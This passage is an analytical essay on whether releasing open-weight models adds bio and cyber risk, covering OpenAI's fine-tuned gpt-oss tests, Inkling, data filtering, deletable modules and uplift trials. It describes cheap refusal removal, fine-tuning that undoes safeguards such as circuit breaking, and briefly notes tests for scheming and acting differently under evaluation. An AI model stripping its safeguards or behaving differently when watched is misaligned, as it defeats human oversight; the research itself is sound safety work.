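The last column shows OpenAI's o3 for comparison. It was one of the company's best hosted models at the time, and OpenAI had judged it to be below High. The team used a version without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get out of a hosted model with clever prompts. OpenAI's two documents disagree about which model did better on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead, while the model card puts o3 first, but a gap of that size means little either way.

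gpt-oss did well on questions that called for written knowledge, but badly when it had to work out why an experiment had failed. The second result bears on the argument that the data was public anyway, because a novice with a stack of papers still lacks the skill to diagnose failures. On this evidence, gpt-oss had some of that skill, but less than a good biologist.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. This supports OpenAI's view that there was little hidden ability left to find. It also means that an attacker could get most of the way to the "worst case" for far less than a million dollars.

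To estimate the added risk, the team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The fine-tuned gpt-oss was the strongest on average. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA and within the margin of error of all three on the Gryphon questions. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly better than the other models both before and after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

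The comparison was uneven because the team did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools. An attacker could do both, so the study understates how dangerous those models could become. It therefore probably overstates the risk gpt-oss adds beyond them, which is the more cautious error.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests. On four sets of questions, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In a broader assessment that included design tasks and manual red-teaming, SecureBio found that the model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

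OpenAI's case that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk got stronger partway through the work because two other companies published models of their own, which raised the baseline for comparison. At first, OpenAI mainly compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, and the fine-tuned model generally did better. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model.

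### Cybersecurity: very little improvement

For the cybersecurity half of the study, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 of these and kept a professional-level set for the final test. Solutions to many of the challenges are online, so the team blocked the websites that carried them. They found no sign of cheating.

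The training raised the model's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving it three percentage points below o3's. The team also tried three other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that many would probably attract attention on someone else's live system.

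In five other tests, the models had to carry out a whole attack on a small simulated network. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it had hints. The tests had no human baseline, but Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could complete all five.

The paper attributes the model's poor results at hacking mainly to general weaknesses in working alone. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising ideas too early. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The explanation is plausible, but if the obstacle is general skill at long tasks and not a lack of hacking knowledge, the finding could go out of date, because new models that are better at long tasks will also be better at hacking.

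Gpt-oss's score of zero is decent evidence that it could not run a complete attack by itself in August 2025, but it doesn't show how close the model was to succeeding. Because every model scored zero, the test also doesn't show whether gpt-oss was closer than the open models already available.

### What outsiders checked, and how OpenAI decided

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. They saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, a hosted model. They also had an hour to question the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

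OpenAI made some substantial changes. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attack stronger, and built TroubleshootingBench so that the results would not depend on procedures the models might have seen online. It declined a request to use a more elaborate set-up for every test, saying the likely gains were small.

METR's own account (2025) is favorable about the testing but less so about the conclusion. METR made 17 of the recommendations and thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its urgent ones. OpenAI took up five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out more of the model's ability, but only two of its six requests for further tests.

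METR's main concern was that OpenAI has never published clear criteria for High. The company told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain its reasoning. METR described o3 as close to the line. It had beaten the experts on all of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using except ProtocolQA. The argument that gpt-oss is safe because it is weaker than o3 therefore depends on a gap between o3 and High that outsiders can't measure.

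Wallace and colleagues did not report scores for ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that OpenAI had launched in July and was treating as High in biology. Those scores would have shown readers what a High result looks like on the same tests and how far below it the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell.

OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed one passage comparing how the draft and final papers treated the thresholds.

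OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, then reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even with the company's best training methods. OpenAI published the weights. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model", but did not say how much. In the version for a 2026 conference, they changed this to say that the results had led them to believe the net new harm was limited. They did not say in either version what result would have stopped the release.

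### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Nearly a year later, a second American company, Thinking Machines Lab, reported a test of this kind. The company, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, published the weights of its Inkling model on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights and accepts text, images and sound. The company released a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July, after it had finished testing that model.

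Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of assessment. The internal tests covered the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. They also covered a wide range of other harmful requests in 17 languages, including some made through images and audio. The company found both models in line with other open-weight models throughout.

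Four outside organizations had early access to Inkling, each with its own subject:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse, meaning breaches of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

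Thinking Machines says none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. It says they also found no safeguards, where relevant, that were meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

In its fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its weapons and cybersecurity tests. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company wrote that it ran the study because refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

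The study credits OpenAI's method but describes a weaker test. OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss and then trained it to be better at biology and hacking, while Thinking Machines describes only training the models to comply. That measures what Inkling can already do without refusals, but not what further training could add. The difference may be small, since most of gpt-oss's gains in biology came without the specialist training, but nobody has shown that the same is true of Inkling.

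Thinking Machines' results are also much harder to check, because its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for dangerous abilities, with refusals intact or removed. Its safety scores cover only refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On one adversarial test, Inkling scored 78%, compared with 71.3% for GLM 5.2 and 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That result is good for ordinary users, but by the company's own reasoning it offers no protection against someone who fine-tunes the model. Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the card was much shorter than usual for an American AI company.

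Thinking Machines based its decision to publish on how much risk its models would add. It reasoned that they were not the most capable available, that people could already download others as strong or stronger in the dangerous areas, and that defenders were already dealing with those. The general scores on the card make this argument plausible for cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%, so an attacker would have had little reason to pick Inkling.

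The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing and running it, might make harmful abilities easier to use. This question matters for the smaller model because a model that is cheaper to run can add to the risk even if it is no more capable than others. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), Inkling-Small can run on a single high-end chip, while Inkling needs at least four, and the smaller model slightly beats the larger one on several coding tests. The company concluded that Inkling-Small did not present a risk of material uplift either, but it hasn't published the analysis.

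### How much a passed test is worth

"Worst case" is a misleading name for these experiments, because they measure only the most dangerous capabilities that one team managed to get out of a model. As with other kinds of elicitation, the result is a lower bound, and it depends on the developer's effort, budget and tools. If OpenAI's copy had been able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, that would have shown conclusively that the model could be made that dangerous, but a failure may mean only that the team had too little data, poor tools or not enough time.

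OpenAI states in its model card that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons why their experiments may have fallen short. Their training dataset was fairly small and did not cover every skill, and the software around the model was simple. They did not try to put back the dangerous material that OpenAI had left out of the original training. Most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

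The invented numbers from the previous section show how much the strength of the test matters. Before testing, the model had a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches 70% of dangerous models, a pass lowers this chance to 1.7%, and the expected harm from publishing is 17, compared with a benefit of 30. If it catches only 30%, a pass lowers the chance to 3.9%, and the expected harm is 39. The developer should publish in the first case but not in the second, even though the observed result is a pass in both.

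Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines has reported a model that failed these tests, so nobody outside the companies knows how well the tests catch dangerous models. A developer could find out more by running the same procedure on a model it already considers dangerous and checking that the model fails.

OpenAI's best argument is that its team was more capable than almost any likely attacker. Few groups have comparable training tools, and the model had already had so much reinforcement learning that more was unlikely to change it dramatically. The other methods the team tried added little, as did having the model answer a biology question many times and taking the most common answer. These are good reasons to think the lower bound was close to the true limit in August 2025.

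These experiments are much weaker evidence of how dangerous a model will be later than of how dangerous it is at release. The weights of gpt-oss will be the same in 2030, but training methods, the software people connect to it and the stronger models they can use to teach it will all be better. Open models have already gained abilities after release with no change to their weights.

METR pointed out another gap. OpenAI's scenario has a single attacker with limited means, so METR did not consider what would happen if a biology company retrained gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and published the result. Someone with much less skill could then start from the company's version. A developer has little control over what other people decide to publish.

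The tests also cover only some kinds of harm. OpenAI fine-tuned only for biology and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines covered more subjects, but it reports running the versions without refusals only on the weapons and cybersecurity tests. Handshake AI's work with vulnerable users therefore provides evidence about Inkling as published, but not about a copy altered for a companion app with the safeguards off.

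Thinking Machines proposes to address such gaps with a staged release, in which outsiders fine-tune a model on the company's servers before anyone can download it. Outsiders would try many more methods than one team could think of. But the company did not do this for Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights were available for download when the model went live on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service.

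Both companies' experiments give only a lower bound on how dangerous a model could become, but comparing it with existing open models partly gets around this. If a new technique in 2027 makes gpt-oss dangerous, it will probably do the same for Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which attackers would already have. The developer then only needs to know that its model's true limit is no higher than those of its rivals. This seems to me the strongest argument in either assessment, though it assumes that the models respond similarly to further training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some may be easier to fine-tune than others.

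Many developers can also use this argument in turn. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies publishing a programming model on the grounds that it poses no serious risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach the High level without a clear jump in any one release, and they recommend assessing absolute risk as well.

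A developer cannot use this argument if its model is clearly ahead of every other open one. The decision to release would then depend on the model's absolute result, and so on how close the developer's own attack had come to the worst that anyone could do. Thinking Machines says that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

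## Experiments that leave dangerous material out of training

One way to test the reply that the training data was public anyway is to train a model without some of that data. If the model becomes less capable, training had turned the text into something usable. That wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because a person might still learn as much from the documents as from the model. But if the model stayed just as capable, the result would strongly support the reply.

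Data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of training, is also a possible safeguard. If it works, the model has no hidden knowledge of the material for fine-tuning to bring out, so an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model.

### A biology filter for a small language model

The most detailed public experiment comes from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data for all but one model. The models were otherwise nearly identical, so the missing text should account for any difference between that model and the others.

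The filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searched the training data for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. The program passed any document with fewer than two of those terms, which cleared about 92%. In the second, a small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labeled, selected which of the remaining documents to drop. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. That share should be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the number of documents.

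The researchers compared a strong filter with a weaker one. The strong filter used no classifier and removed every document the keywords caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final phase on selected text. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5% of documents there. In that phase, the classifier kept almost half of the documents the keywords had caught, so a keyword list alone probably removes a lot of ordinary science.

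To see what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model being tested never sees the options side by side.

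The filtered models scored at about chance in the harder format and also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple choice. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

That result clearly counts against the simplest form of the public-data reply. The removed documents came from a public dataset of web pages and similar text, and models trained without them could not answer questions that a model trained with them could. But the models were small and fairly weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it got about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, which is barely better than always picking the longest answer.

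### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents the keywords came from, for about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after their main training run.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, the main rival method, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of a dangerous subject. A business that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

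In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study (2025), Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, and describes 10,000 rounds as not very much in absolute terms. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour.

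O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of dangerous material might be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. The comparison is rough because the $200,000 also paid for writing the questions. A state program or a well-funded group could afford that much. The filter is most likely to stop people who can rent a chip but have no expert to tell them which papers to collect.

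The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the final phase of training. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text on the subject made the models better at spotting the likely answer. If so, the test partly measures familiarity with the vocabulary, and a score that rises during an attack doesn't always mean that the model has learned something dangerous.

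### Giving the model the missing information

Filtering had a much larger weakness, in that the models could still use facts they had missed in training if the prompt supplied them. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude write a question about each that was hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

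Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using biology text, even when the text contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

Someone defending open release could take this as support for the public-data reply, because if a filtered model with a search engine is as good as an unfiltered one, the dangerous text was never hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that when a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably offers limited uplift.

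I find this only partly convincing. Each question was designed so that one short abstract contained the answer, so the questions test reading. They don't test whether a model trained on the whole literature is better at combining papers and diagnosing failed experiments than one given a page at a time. Retrieval does seem to help, since a web browser helped gpt-oss in biology even though OpenAI had left some dangerous material out of its training.

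### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

A second comparison, in a different subject, involves Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in the biology experiment. Moonshot announced it in late October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

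During that extra training, the model kept getting better at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the fullest account of Moonshot's response. The company traced the skill to security-related text in the mid-training data and to a group of security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Mid-training is the phase between the first long training run and post-training. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That description is generous, because the training included security tasks, but the company does seem to have wanted general coding ability.

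For the open release, Moonshot took the security material out of both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then ran an internal test in which the model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defenses switched on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, the model had to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts.

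The scores in the middle column below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column is inferred from those scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
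| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, though a multiple of 21 would also fit. If there were only 21, removing the security material lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Chance would not easily explain the rise from seven tasks to 17.

Even if the figures are taken at face value, the removal had little effect. The score rose by 48 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, about five sixths of the 57 points it would have risen without the removal. The most likely reason is that writing an exploit draws on the same abilities as fixing a bug. Both require a programmer to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about where it goes wrong, test it and try again. Moonshot gave the model much more practice at this and removed only the part labeled as security.

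The timing of the removal probably mattered too. O'Brien and colleagues kept the biology material out from the start of training. K3.1 Pro was built on Kimi K3, and Moonshot made the cuts that Maier describes in later stages of training, which limited how much more the model would learn about hacking. Whatever K3 had already learned about it in pretraining was presumably still in the weights.

The test also favors general skill. The model had the source code and a hint, so it already had most of the information it needed, as in the biology test with the abstract supplied. Real attackers often have the source code too, because the code of programs like the Linux kernel is public. In biology, a filter can at least hide a fact that the user doesn't have, whereas anyone with enough skill can find a software flaw by examining the target.

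### Moonshot's release principle

Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It argued that K3.1 Pro meets this standard because the model remains behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. It also argued that capability should spread gradually and that defenders need open models, for example to audit old software that rarely gets a security review.

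This argument measures marginal risk against a moving baseline, and its weakness is that the baseline includes closed models. A closed model three months ahead comes with service-level safeguards that downloaded weights lack, so an open model can stay behind the frontier and still give new capabilities to people whom providers would have banned. A stricter rule would compare the model with other open models. On Moonshot's own figures, the version with the security material would have beaten DeepSeek's model, but the released version didn't. The cuts might have kept K3.1 Pro from setting a new high score among open models on that test, though with 21 tasks the margin would be a single task either way.

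Maier praised Moonshot for publishing a comparison with and without the data, which is rare, and suggested asking other developers for the same. He also criticized it for basing its case on an internal benchmark that outsiders could not check. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can test the released model, but they would also need the unreleased version to measure the effect of removing the data.

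### What outsiders measured after 4 November

In December, the UK AI Security Institute published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), with results from its own simulated networks, in which a model has to break in and work its way through several machines. The institute reported that the two models did about equally well on three new networks with stronger defenses than its earlier ones. Neither completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level.

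K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, about five months before the K3.1 Pro weights were published. This fits Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind. But the claim rules out little, since the model that Moonshot had deliberately weakened was still more capable of attacks than any other model of its kind that anyone could download.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the institute switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison and ran K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's API. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful run cost about $42. Removing training data had not made the model refuse to carry out attacks, and Moonshot evidently had not added refusals by other means.

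The institute's result doesn't show whether further training would restore the skill that Moonshot removed. No outside group appears to have published a test of this, although it is the most important test for weights that anyone can retrain. Retraining might work because security exercises with worked solutions are widely available online, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues hope for in biology. But OpenAI's fine-tuning on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss, perhaps because specialized hacking data adds little to a model that already codes well. If so, that would explain why Moonshot achieved little by removing such data, and an attacker would gain little by restoring it.

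### Modules that a developer can delete

A developer who filters training data must decide which subjects are dangerous before the most expensive part of training. If red-teaming later finds a dangerous ability in a subject that nobody filtered, the cleanest remedy is to remove that material and retrain the model from scratch. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because a company that wanted one version for a vetted laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models.

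In July, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) described an alternative that Anthropic and the company AE Studio had worked on. For each sensitive subject, the researchers add a small group of extra weights, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but the training process adjusts the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes leaves unchanged. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the researchers occasionally switch on a module at random so that the model works well with or without it. After training, they can delete the module.

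The main experiment trained models with 800 million weights on data that included text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the data. Deleting the modules removed the model's ability in a subject nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the removal survived hostile fine-tuning about as well. When the researchers instead applied an unlearning method to a finished model, fine-tuning restored its ability almost to the original level.

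Modules did better than filtering when the researchers hid the labels on half the training data. A filter lets unlabeled virology text through, and the model learns from it. With all the modules switched on for unlabeled text, the virology module still learned most of the virology, and deleting that module left the model with less virology knowledge than filtering did. This could be an advantage on web-scale data, which nobody can label completely. However, real labeling errors are less random than the ones in the experiment, and the researchers list this as an open question.

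This approach is appealing for open weights because a developer could red-team the model with different modules in place, then publish a version without the ones that proved dangerous and keep the full model for vetted users. Unlike with filtering, the developer would see the test results before deciding what to leave out. In a July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei named this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

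The method is a long way from that use. The largest model in the study had 5 billion weights, and the researchers have yet to work out how to train such a model to follow instructions. They also scored each model on how well it predicted text, by finding how far through training a model trained on everything had been when it predicted equally well. By this measure, larger models fell further behind in the deleted subject, which is encouraging. In absolute terms, though, they were still better at it than smaller models. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights has to consider the absolute level, because making a virus or attacking a server is no harder just because a better model exists.

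### Models trained on DNA

Developers of some biological models, which learn from genetic sequences, have excluded dangerous data for longer than developers of language models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners published with open weights in 2025, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and found that this made the model perform poorly on those viruses. The sequences were in public databases, so this is another case where leaving out public data removed an ability.

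*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the exclusion would last by fine-tuning Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting the sequences of viruses it had not seen. It also showed a weak ability to pick out mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape immunity, although the fine-tuning data included no sequences from that virus. It scored 0.6 on that task, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

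So the attack worked to some degree, and it did not require the expensive collection of documents that might slow down someone attacking a language model. The omitted sequences are already sorted and labeled, and anyone can download most of them for free. Excluding data protects less when the data is easy to find and ready to use. In this respect the public-data reply is right, though as an argument against relying on filters.

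### Rare facts and general skill

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge but fails for tendencies. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one such family of models, they found that filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. A model needs no special facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it can learn either habit from almost any part of its training data.

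The example of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that this idea may also apply to skills. Hacking requires knowledge, but much of the ability seems to come from ordinary programming skill, which nobody would remove from a coding model. If so, filtering should work when the danger depends on rare facts but do little when it comes from general competence.

The results suggest this but don't establish it. The biology and hacking experiments differ in almost everything besides the subject, including model size, the stage at which the data was removed, and whether the test required answers or actions. Moonshot's data cuts might have had more effect if the company had made them from the start. In a US government test, NIST reported, K3 produced no full exploits on 41 samples, while the strongest models produced about 20. The Decoder suggested that distillation may instead explain this gap. That is a hypothesis,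 but if it is right, the choice of training data matters more for hacking than Moonshot's comparison implies.

Biology also takes both factual knowledge and skill. Troubleshooting a failed experiment is closer to debugging than to recalling a fact, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test it. A large model trained without the dangerous papers might still reason well about cell cultures from harmless ones, as K3.1 Pro reasons about exploits from harmless code. To find out, a developer would have to train one large model with the dangerous biology and another without it, remove the refusals from both, give both a browser, and compare them on laboratory problems. It would also have to do the same for hacking, leaving out the security material from the start of training. Filtering out the biology took little compute, but training a second frontier model for comparison would take a lot, which may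 be why the cleanest evidence still comes from a model with 6.9 billion weights.

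## Trials of people with a model against people with only the internet

Filtering experiments compare one model with another, so they don't show whether a person does better with a model than with a search engine. Researchers can test that with a randomized trial. They recruit volunteers, randomly assign each one to use the internet alone or the internet plus a model, and give everyone the same task. Graders then score the results without knowing which group each came from. The difference between the two groups' scores is the uplift.

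Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more skilled or more motivated. With enough volunteers, randomizing spreads these differences about evenly between the groups. The group with the model can do worse than the group with only the internet, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label.

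The internet-only group lets researchers test the reply that the data was already public. If volunteers with a model write a competent plan, researchers need a comparison group to tell whether they could have written an equally competent one from search results.

### Three early studies

The first exercise with an open-weight model had no internet-only comparison group. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...*, describe a hackathon at MIT with 17 participants, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants played bioterrorists trying to obtain a virus from a historical pandemic, and typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama 2 70B, then the largest model with public weights. One was Meta's own version, and the other was a copy that outsiders had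 fine-tuned to answer anything and the researchers had trained further on virology papers.

Meta's version refused almost every request, while the altered one almost always tried to help. No participant gathered everything they needed in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. Whenever participants missed something, the researchers asked the altered model about it themselves and found that it could answer. Removing the refusals cost about $200, and the virology training cost $20 but made no noticeable difference.

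The exercise showed that Llama 2 had relevant knowledge and that its refusals could be removed cheaply, but it couldn't show whether 17 people with only a browser would have got as far. OpenAI raised this problem a few months later about several early exercises, including this one. Gopal and colleagues had partly anticipated it, writing that they were not claiming the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that a model makes it quicker to understand and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". That is plausible, but measuring how much quicker would have required a comparison group.

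RAND, an American research institute, ran one such trial, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three each planned an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. In every scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. RAND used two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

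Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But only four teams worked without a model, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better.

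Who was on the team seemed to matter more. RAND added a team of people who were very experienced with language models but not with biology or attack planning, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Judging by the chat logs, the team owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published papers. Walsh (2024) highlighted this result in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The score should be discounted somewhat, because fewer experts rated the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Still, the result supports the public-data reply fairly well, at least for 2023 models.

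One of the two models RAND used refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to Google. Someone with an open-weight model altered to remove refusals would not have had this problem. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Of those given GPT-4, the biologists had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version with its refusals. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

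GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The biologists may have gained more because of their expertise or because only they had the model without refusals, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Neither gain was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI applied a stricter threshold to account for comparing the groups on many tasks and measures. The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also points out that such corrections guard against false alarms, while in safety testing a missed danger may be the worse mistake.

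All three studies used models that are now badly out of date. By August 2025 anyone could download gpt-oss, which outscored human experts on written questions about the same five stages once its refusals were removed. The leading open-weight models have improved a lot since then. The early results are now useful mostly for what researchers learned about running such trials.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

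*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that, unlike those above, required laboratory work. Active Site, a research group, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They came to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless.

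The instructions gave participants a goal but no method, so they had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the same internet access, but with AI tools blocked.

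The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Some of the success rates below for single tasks are inferred from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
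|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

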